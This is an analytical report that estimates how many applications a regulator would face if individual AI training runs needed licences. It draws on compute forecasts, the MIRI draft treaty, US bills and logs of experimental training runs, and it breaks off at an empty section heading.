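# Expected applications and regulator capacity for licensing individual AI training runs

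## What licensing each training run would involve

Licensing individual AI training runs would require a developer to get a government's approval before training a large AI model. No country requires such a licence today. The idea appears in proposals for slowing or halting the development of advanced AI, usually with a size limit that exempts small training runs. Whether an agency could run such a system depends on how many applications arrive in a year and how much work each one takes. Existing licensing agencies give some guide to both. The closest comparison is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, which decides tens of thousands of applications a year.

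### Training runs and their size

A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers whose values are set by training. A model can have hundreds of billions of them. To train a language model, computers take a batch of text split into word fragments (tokens), have the model predict each next token, measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over the whole body of data. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, from its start until the model is finished or abandoned. Developers often follow it with post-training, in which they train the finished model further by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

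The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it uses. One FLOP is a single basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. There are two common ways to estimate the total, and a regulator could check one against the other. The first starts from the model. In the standard design, each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections, so

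training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The other estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the duration of the run. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. The table assumes that developers achieve 40 per cent of this speed and rent each chip for $2.50 an hour.

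| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed to finish in 29 days | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10 | $17,000 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | $1.7 million |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | $17 million |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | $170 million |

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a legal duty applies. Most thresholds in laws and proposals are fixed numbers. A legislature could instead choose a relative threshold, set at a fraction of the largest run to date, which would rise as runs grow. A fixed threshold covers more and more developers as computing gets cheaper, which would add considerably to a licensing agency's workload.

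### Licences, notifications, general authorizations and bans

Under case-by-case licensing, each run needs its own application and decision, and the developer cannot start until the regulator approves. Under a notification duty, the developer must tell the regulator about the run but can proceed without waiting for an answer, and officials can choose which notices to examine more closely. A general authorization permits a whole class of runs in advance, such as all those below a certain size that use familiar methods. Developers check for themselves whether they qualify, while the regulator writes the conditions and audits compliance. A ban produces no applications, but someone still has to detect violations.

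These arrangements can use the same threshold and still need very different agencies. Case-by-case licensing is the only one that requires an official to decide on every additional run, and the developer's chips and engineers may sit idle in the meantime.

The two best-known compute thresholds now in law do not require a licence to train. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and, among other duties, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The California threshold counts compute from the original run and from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement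 learning. A licensing statute would have to specify whether later training counts, since a rule that counted only the original run would let a developer stay under the threshold by moving work into post-training.

The workload also depends on when the regulator grants approval. If it approves runs before training, it must review plans for runs that developers later abandon, which it would never see if it only approved models before deployment. It would also have only a plan to examine, rather than a finished system it could test.

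### The MIRI draft agreement

The proposal closest to case-by-case licensing comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from coalition authorities, who would also monitor them. Smaller runs would not need approval or monitoring.

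Scher and colleagues would ban the largest runs because they doubt that a licensing authority could tell a safe run from a dangerous one. They argue that nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Nor does anyone know how large a run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous. They set the threshold low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. It would be illegal to start a new run the size of DeepSeek-R1, an openly downloadable Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate they use, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

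The leading AI companies would file no applications for their flagship models, because no one could approve them. Applications would come from the tier below, where runs cost between about $17,000 and $1.7 million on the table's assumptions. Universities, start-ups and ordinary companies with a machine-learning team can afford runs in much of that range. A licensing office under this agreement would therefore deal with many applicants of modest means, few of which have a regulatory affairs department.

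Under the draft agreement, inspectors verify that medium-scale training uses only approved methods, for example from a whitelist, and contains no new algorithms. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had broken that restriction. For a routine run, a reviewer would mostly compare a training recipe with a list. That is a narrower job than judging whether the resulting model could help someone build a weapon, and it should take fewer hours. The difficult applications would be those where the developer has slightly altered a listed method and the reviewer must decide whether it counts as new.

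The coalition would monitor training runs as well as approve them. The agreement forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility; 16 of these chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Inside the facilities, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. A private cluster of 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. At the bottom of the approval tier, the system would therefore depend heavily on small developers applying voluntarily.

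Developers planning runs below the threshold would have a reason to apply for licenses. A related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It presumes that unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A cautious developer planning a run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP might well apply in case the run grew. Such applications would add to the number predicted by counting models above the threshold.

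The MIRI draft encourages explicit exemptions for safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, which would reduce the number of applications much as a general authorization would. The whitelist could do the same if the coalition allowed any medium-sized run using listed methods to go ahead after only a declaration from the developer. As drafted, however, the agreement requires approval for medium-sized runs, a wide category because the upper threshold is a hundred times the lower one.

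The thresholds may also move. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would produce what 10^24 produces now, and a coalition would have to lower both thresholds ninefold to hold capability constant. The approval tier would then start near 10^21, where runs cost even less. The research restrictions are partly meant to prevent these algorithmic gains. A licensing office should still expect pressure to lower the thresholds, because some research might evade the restrictions and algorithms would improve somewhat before the agreement came into force.

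A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification, under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Much of the detail would go into annexes, and the draft describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study. It cites the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a precedent. That treaty set the principle of inspection, and each country then settled the specifics with the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a reasonable way to write a treaty, but it leaves the size of the inspectorate to be worked out from its tasks.

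### Two bills in the US Congress

American bills have aimed at the other end of the scale. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

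The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, were accessible to users in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations. The office would have had 90 days to review each model before deployment. Training itself needed no licence, although the bill defined developers to include anyone who had taken steps to start a covered run or who fine-tuned a covered model. A single openly released model above the threshold might attract hundreds of fine-tuners, and the number of reviews would have depended on how the office treated their versions.

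S. 5616 is unusual in addressing staffing. It would have let the head of the office appoint up to 50 people outside the ordinary federal rules on hiring, pay and dismissal, and the office could have employed more people under those rules. Eight agencies, including BIS and the National Security Agency, would each have lent at least one employee for at least a year. The bill required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, so its sponsors evidently had in mind a small group of specialists studying a few very large models closely.

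Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more ambitious bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

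A charter applies to a company and could cover many runs, so it is not by itself a licence to train a particular model. But according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would also require firms to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Submitting a plan would amount to applying for a licence if developers had to wait for the department to accept it, but would be a notification if they only had to file it. The department's own rules would probably determine which applies, and this could change the number of decisions severalfold.

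Under the bill, a shortage of reviewers would prolong the pause for every developer above the threshold, because the department must be fully staffed before the pause can end. In most licensing systems, a shortage just makes the queue longer. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a regulator that is "up and running" with model review processes in place, but gives no headcount. Someone would have to decide what "fully staffed" means, and opponents of AI development would probably choose a different number than AI companies would.

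The number of runs the department could approve is disputed. The bill bars any system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate such research, and concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already make. The magazine is hostile to the bill, but the inference looks sound if the sponsors' description is accurate. In that case, the department would no longer review the largest runs, much as under the MIRI agreement, and would spend its time on large models with narrower abilities. It would also have to test for the traits, which a reviewer cannot reliably predict from a training plan.

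The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports. Its threshold is still worth carrying forward, together with MIRI's 10^22 and 10^24 and the 10^26 of S. 5616, because the four lines span a ten-thousandfold range in the size of run and produce very different numbers of applicants. For any of them, the staffing question has the same form. An employee has about 1,500 productive hours in a year, so the 50 exempt appointees of S. 5616 could have supplied 75,000 hours, enough for 100 reviews of 750 hours each or 7,500 reviews of ten hours. In general:

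staff needed = applications per year × review hours per application ÷ productive hours per employee per year.

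## How many models cross each compute threshold in a year

No government keeps a full record of training runs, so forecasts of application volume start from public lists of finished models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps the main list and estimates models' training compute from papers, announcements, hardware and test scores. Two forecasts from spring 2025 use this list: Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They roughly agree about 2026 and diverge after that. Both count only released models, so they omit training runs that never lead to a release. Both also give running totals, but a regulator needs yearly numbers, because a model licensed in 2026 needs no new application in 2027.

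### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's forecast covers "notable" models. Epoch AI considers a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to develop, had over a million monthly users or had clear historical importance. The forecast counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training its V3 model, does not add to the total.

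Three of the forecast's six inputs determine the size of the largest training run in each future year: investment in its hardware, computing power per dollar, and the length of the run. For early 2025, Epoch AI assumes about $3 billion of hardware, a price of $24,000 to $48,000 per H100 chip including its server and networking, and a run of 100 days. At $36,000 a chip, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they complete about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is close to Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, the xAI model that in February 2025 became the first in the database above 10^26. Epoch expects investment to grow about threefold a year, computing power per dollar 1.3-fold, and the length of runs about 13 per cent. Together, these rates nearly match the historical growth of 4.6 times a year in the size of the largest run.

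The other three inputs determine how many other models there are and how much compute each uses. Epoch compares the compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 with that of the largest run of its time. This gives a distribution with a few models near the top and a long tail of smaller ones. Epoch then sets how many models a year will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, reshapes the distribution to match, and sets the total number of notable models a year. Finally, it draws that many models at random from the distribution, scales them to the projected largest run, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

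Epoch varies three of the inputs across three scenarios. The last row of the table converts the totals into an annual average.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
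| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| New models above 10^26 a year, 2027 to 2029 | 17 | 68 | 149 |

In the median scenario, existing trends continue. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction but find the results disappointing, so they stop expanding, and only one or two keep investing at that level. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and spread their money over many developers.

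Limits on electricity supply make the aggressive scenario implausible. Epoch originally assumed a $2 trillion cluster, then halved that figure after calculating how much power training would need. Even after that cut, training the aggressive scenario's models would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while Epoch expects about 100 gigawatts to be available for all uses of AI. The median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts. Epoch considers the aggressive scenario possible but unlikely, so its 149 applications a year at 10^26 should be treated as an upper bound, not as equally likely as the other two scenarios' figures.

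Epoch also tested which inputs matter most by varying each between its extremes while holding the others fixed. In the first years, the count above 10^26 depends heavily on how many developers train models with close to the compute of the largest run. By 2030 that input hardly matters, because the largest runs will be far above 10^26 and an average notable model will exceed it. The total number of notable models and the distribution of their sizes matter throughout. Using the 2017 size distribution instead of the 2010 one changes the counts by up to a factor of two. Investment matters less, and hardware efficiency and run length matter very little. The number of organisations able to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run is therefore a better guide to a licensing office's future caseload than the budget of the richest developer.

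To check the method, Epoch applied it to older data and compared the predictions with the models released in 2024. Across the four highest thresholds, the predictions missed by an average of five models using data up to 2022, and by 8.5 using data up to 2019. Those errors are respectable for a period that included the arrival of large language models, but the counts were small then. By Kumar and Manning's figures, only about 20 models passed 10^25 in 2024, so an error of five would be large for an agency planning its staff. The test also extrapolated the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and hardware, so it provides little evidence about whether Epoch's investment figures are right.

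### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning, at the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, start from the total amount of computing used for AI and divide it up. They combine two estimates of its annual growth. The first is a factor of 3.4, from a forecast of chip supply, and the second is a factor of 6.3, the growth of training compute in Epoch's database from 2017 to 2023. They give the first estimate three times the weight of the second, for a combined factor of about 4.1 a year. They then assume that developers spend 40 per cent of this computing on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to serving users, running experiments and other work.

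Next they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, the share of each year's compute that went to models up to a given size follows a simple rule:

share of compute = (model size ÷ size of the largest model)^k,

where k has varied between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90 per cent of the compute, models in the next tenfold band down receive 9 per cent, and so on. Each band has a tenth of the compute of the band above but its models are a tenth of the size, so each contains about the same number of models. If k is below 1, the lower bands contain more.

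The last step is to set the size of the largest model. Kumar and Manning assume that it uses between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's training compute, with lower values more likely because they expect more companies to compete at the top. In their worked example, each tenfold band holds only about five models if the largest model takes half of all training compute, but 56 if it takes 5 per cent. The program fills each band with randomly drawn models until it has used up the band's compute, and repeats this 1,000 times.

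The forecast is for 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). These 90 per cent intervals account for uncertainty about the growth rate, the value of k and the share of the largest model, but not for the many models missing from the database.

When Kumar and Manning ran the procedure for 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell inside the intervals. For 2023, they estimated between 13 and 44 models above 10^24, and the database had 19. This is limited evidence for the procedure because they had fitted it to data from the same years. The 2024 result is stronger evidence because the only data they used from that year was the size of the largest model. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24.

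### From running totals to yearly flows

Epoch's median scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028. That implies about 20 new models in 2026 and 50 in 2027. The yearly figures in the table come from the same subtraction for both forecasts. They are approximate because subtracting one median total from the next does not give the exact median of yearly additions.

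| New models in the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Above 10^26, Epoch AI | 10 | 20 | 50 | about 78 |
| Above 10^27, Kumar and Manning | 0 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

Epoch's last figure is the average for 2028 and 2029. At the upper end of Kumar and Manning's range, 55 models would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2026 and 105 would cross it in 2028.

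The forecasts diverge in 2027 mainly because only Kumar and Manning limit total compute to a budget. When they cut the share of compute used for training from 40 to 30 per cent, training compute grows by about 3.1 times that year rather than 4.1. In Epoch's forecast, which has no such limit, the number of notable models grows by 18 per cent a year and the largest run keeps expanding. Which forecast is more accurate depends on how developers divide their chips between training new models and running existing ones, which they rarely publish.

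Kumar and Manning, like Epoch, date a model by its release, but a developer would apply for a license before starting a training run, which might last three months, and before the testing that follows. If applications came half a year ahead of release, Epoch's median would imply about 35 applications in 2026 instead of 20. The licensing office would be deciding on some of the most expensive industrial projects in the world, but its caseload at 10^26 would still stay in the dozens for several years, a very different scale from BIS's.

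### How the forecasts compare with known models

The most careful public count of models by compute threshold dates from mid-2025. Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from the developers with enough hardware, searched benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads, and identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It could not rule out that another 22 were also above the threshold.

| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
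|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Meta, xAI, Inflection | United States | 2 each |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 |
| ByteDance, Huawei | China | 1 each |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

Kumar and Manning's medians for 10^25 rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, so the count of 33 in the middle of the year fits their trend almost exactly. Twelve developers made all 33 models, and three of them made 19. An American licensing office would have had seven applicants, most of them returning. Compute is even more concentrated by country than models are. In *Old/New*, Poleg charts Epoch's data to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute.

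The compute estimates for individual models are uncertain. Where developers published too little, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates within that factor of the 10^25 threshold. A regulator with access to developers' records would have fewer doubtful cases, because developers know their own compute much more precisely, but outsiders forecasting the regulator's workload do not have those records.

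*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows that the data leave even a one-year forecast very uncertain. Its intervals for the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007. Epoch's count of 33 already exceeds the lower figure, and the upper one would require far more developers with large clusters than anyone has found.

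Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contained only two models with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch labelled the Claude estimate speculative. A more recent Epoch summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. That is barely more than Grok-3, whereas at a growth rate of 4.6 times a year the largest run would have reached about 2 × 10^27 within a year of Grok-3's release.

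Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains the pause. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000. The run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for its users and experiments. Companies had meanwhile found that they could improve models more cheaply through post-training. According to Epoch, GPT-5's original training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a new original run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, whereas Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two such models by the end of 2026.

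If the largest runs have stayed near 5 × 10^26, Epoch's figure of 20 new models above 10^26 in 2026 may be too high. The threshold would then be a fifth of the largest run, and Kumar and Manning's distribution puts about ten models a year above that level. But the known record surely misses some large runs, because leading developers now publish few details of their training. These developers also have the means to do many more large runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that spending on compute grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 costs $170 million at the rental prices used earlier, so that quarter's spending would pay for almost 60 such runs,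 though much of the money goes to serving users and running experiments.

A range of 10 to 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP seems reasonable for 2026, and 23 to 50 for 2027. Growth in chip sales gives some support to the lower half of the 2027 range, because it is closer to the slower of Kumar and Manning's two growth estimates. When they give the slower estimate 90% of the weight, their median for the end of 2028 drops from 81 models to 64.

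### Undercounting at low thresholds

These forecasts work best at the highest compute thresholds, where almost every model is well known enough to count as notable. At lower thresholds, the data leave out many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. It rated 156 of them notable and had compute estimates for 84 of those. A forecast based on those 84 would be too low by a factor of about four, even if Epoch had found every model above 10^23 FLOP.

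Epoch has certainly not found every large model. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes how Epoch searched benchmark tables, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. Searches in Chinese turned up many large models that Epoch's staff had never heard of. Other models may be inside commercial products, such as security software or customer-service chatbots, whose makers do not say whether they trained a model themselves or rent someone else's. Some developers do not announce their models at all.

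Kumar and Manning partly correct for small models that may be missing from the database, which would make the true value of k lower than it appears. Setting k between 0.5 and 0.7 raises their median estimate of the total number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359, and the number of new models in 2028 from 48 to 160. The correction has a large effect on these counts because 10^25 will be well below the largest runs by then.

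The undercount matters most for the MIRI draft agreement, which requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Neither forecast covers that range, but the counts above 10^23 allow a rough estimate. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models above 10^23 and 86 more that might have been. Fourteen months later, Epoch had at least 324. The number grew by about 135 a year if all 86 uncertain models were above 10^23, or by about 210 if none were. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, about two-thirds of the models above 10^23 were below 10^24. If that share held, 90 to 140 models a year would fall between 10^23 and 10^24, the upper half of MIRI's approval tier.

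The lower half, from 10^22 to 10^23, would contain as many models as the upper half if k is 1, and two and a half times as many if k is 0.6. The whole tier would then produce between about 200 and 500 released models a year. This range assumes that the pace of 2024 and 2025 continues, that the 2023 mix of sizes still holds, and that Epoch's later additions were mostly new models rather than old ones it had overlooked. It is more likely too low than too high, because training has become cheaper since 2023 and a treaty that banned runs above 10^24 would push some developers who now train larger models down into this tier.

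Counting later versions as separate models could raise the number at any threshold. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything derived from it as one model. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. That excludes ordinary fine-tuning but could include a long programme of reinforcement learning. If a statute required an application for each substantial round of post-training, a successful base model would lead to several applications, which the published forecasts don't include.

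### Thresholds that rise with the largest run

A relative threshold would avoid most of this growth. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which the regulator finds the largest training run to date at the start of each quarter and covers any new run at least a tenth as large. For each year from 2025 to 2028, they forecast a median of 14 to 16 models within this factor of ten, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. A factor of about three would capture 6 to 8 models a year, and a factor of about 30 would capture 20 to 24.

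The forecast is stable largely because Kumar and Manning assume the same range of compute concentration every year. Suppose the largest model takes 16 per cent of the year's training compute, about the middle of their assumed range. Models within a factor of ten of the largest share 90 per cent of the compute, and a typical one is about a third as large as the largest, so it uses about 5 per cent. That leaves room for about 18 such models, whether the year's total is 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP, because the count depends only on how concentrated the compute is.

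The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI treats this number as an input and allows it to range from 3 to 56 in 2030. A relative threshold therefore prevents the regulator's caseload from growing just because runs get larger, but not from growing as more companies compete at the top. Even so, it would keep the caseload within a range that one office could plan for.

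Erben and colleagues argue for such a rule because a regulator can assess only so many models, and the threshold should yield a number it can manage. They recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 as a start. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would soon fall further below the largest runs, so they also want reviews twice a year. Compute for those runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for roughly a doubling before the next.

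Erben and colleagues also see practical difficulties with tying the threshold automatically to the largest run. A developer planning a run for next year could not be sure whether it would need a licence. Leading companies might time their announcements to move the threshold. If one company disclosed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 and exempt nearly every model known today, including that company's own smaller ones. Tying the threshold to the general trend in large runs instead of the single largest would reduce this problem. They tentatively prefer to let a permanent expert body adjust the threshold, though such a body would need skilled staff of its own.

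### The objection from better algorithms

A rising compute threshold exempts more capable models each year. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, observe that gains in algorithmic efficiency may weaken the link between any given threshold and risk over time. Under a fixed threshold, models trained just below it become more capable only as algorithms improve. A relative threshold that rises also lets developers train those models with more compute, which further increases their capability.

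If the licensing threshold stays at a tenth of the largest run's compute, a developer could, after about ten months, train without a licence a model equal to the most capable one the regulator reviewed this year. This assumes that the largest run grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A run just under next year's threshold would then match a run of 15 times this year's threshold using this year's methods, because it would use five times as much compute and get three times as much out of each operation. This year's largest run is only ten times the threshold. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI, which makes the interval between eight and 13 months. If the threshold were fixed at a tenth of today's largest run, the interval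 would be about two years with threefold annual improvement in algorithms.

Erben and colleagues reply that they want the threshold to alert the regulator to new capabilities, which usually appear first in the largest models. Once the regulator has learned what those models can do, it can deal with cheaper imitations by other means. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. They add that a given capability becomes less dangerous over time as people learn to guard against it, partly with the help of other AI models. They also argue that lowering the threshold fast enough to hold capability constant would bring in many older models that nobody considers a serious risk.

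The reply about adaptation is the weakest. Some defences, such as software patches, might be in place within ten months, but others, such as better protection against engineered diseases, would take years. Their last reply is about workload, and Kumar and Manning's figures indicate its size. Two years of threefold progress would require lowering a 10^26 threshold to about 10^25. That would raise the number of new models above the threshold in 2028 from 34 to 48 on their main assumptions, and from 58 to 160 with the correction for small models missing from the data. An agency could probably absorb the first increase, but the second would nearly triple its caseload.

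A relative threshold suits a regulator that wants to study the newest models before their successors arrive, but not a proposal to stop AI from exceeding a certain level of capability, such as MIRI's. The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A licensing threshold set at a tenth of the largest existing model's training compute would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so every run it covered would already be illegal.

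Developers can also get more from a model by using more compute when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the illustrative example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if a model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. A hundredfold reduction would move a run from the top of any of these ranges to well below a relative threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that companies might also keep the same base model and improve it through post-training that uses little compute. They wrote that this would defeat compute thresholds entirely, but that they saw no sign of it. GPT-5 was at least a partial example. Post-training has since come to use enough compute to matter under a threshold that counts it, and Transformer reports that its cost was approaching that of the original run by late 2025.

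## How many training runs lie behind each released model

A developer that needs approval before each training run would have to apply for runs that the public never hears about. Kyutai, a privately funded French AI laboratory, kept unusually full logs of such runs while developing Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) used those logs to count 3,534 training runs over nine months, 1,472 of which failed. A forecast based on released models would count the whole project once. The total of 3,534 excludes runs for the text model on which Kyutai built Moshi.

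Most of those runs were far too small to need a licence under any of the proposals. An H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a run reaches 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold in the MIRI draft, after 290 chip-days. Of the Moshi runs, 42 per cent took less than one chip-day. The 13 per cent that took more than about a chip-month used 89 per cent of the computing time, and only 19 runs took more than three chip-years.

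At least 19 Moshi runs therefore passed 10^22. The size rule that Kumar and Manning use for released models gives an estimate of 60 to 110 when fitted to these shares. The estimate would be nearer 35 to 65 if Kyutai's chips achieved only 20 per cent of full speed. None of the runs can have reached 10^24, which takes about 80 chip-years, because the runs above five chip-years used less than that combined. The project would therefore have produced dozens of applications at a threshold of 10^22 and none at 10^24.

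### Failed runs, restarts and experiments

A more conventional project would file far fewer applications. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The team ran more than 100 experiments, most of which changed one feature of the model or its data. It also abandoned its main run after a trillion tokens because of a technical fault and started again. The compute for each kind of run can be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

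| SmolLM3 run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 1 billion | 45 billion | 2.7 × 10^20 |
| Full-size experiment | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| Abandoned main run | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Final main run | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |

Of the project's more than 100 runs, only the two main ones passed 10^22, so the project would have needed two applications. The final run took 63 per cent of the project's chip time, compared with less than 4 per cent for Moshi. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute much of the difference between projects to novelty. Kyutai's total computing was about 6.5 times that of the final run for its fairly standard text model, but about 40 times for its speech model, which had few precedents. For the latest OLMo models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, final training took 18 per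 cent of the computing.

Developers usually test ideas on models much smaller than the one they intend to release. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, uses 32 billion parameters per token and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Hugging Face reports that Kimi K2's developers ran some experiments on a model that uses half a billion parameters per token, which takes 1/64 as much computing. Training that model would use 10^22 FLOP only after more than 3 trillion tokens. The number of applications per release therefore depends on how far the threshold is below the developer's largest run. A threshold close to the size of that run would cover few experiments, while one a hundred times lower would cover many.

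Restarts need their own rule. Hardware failures often interrupt long runs, so developers regularly save the model's state and resume from the last saved copy. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a course given at a US government laboratory, allotted about 30 minutes of teaching to starting a run and 60 to keeping it running. A regulator could reasonably treat a resumed run as the same run. SmolLM3's restart is harder to classify, because the team corrected a fault and started again from scratch. Requiring a new application for that restart would double the model's count, although the reviewer would have almost nothing new to read.

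### Post-training and later versions

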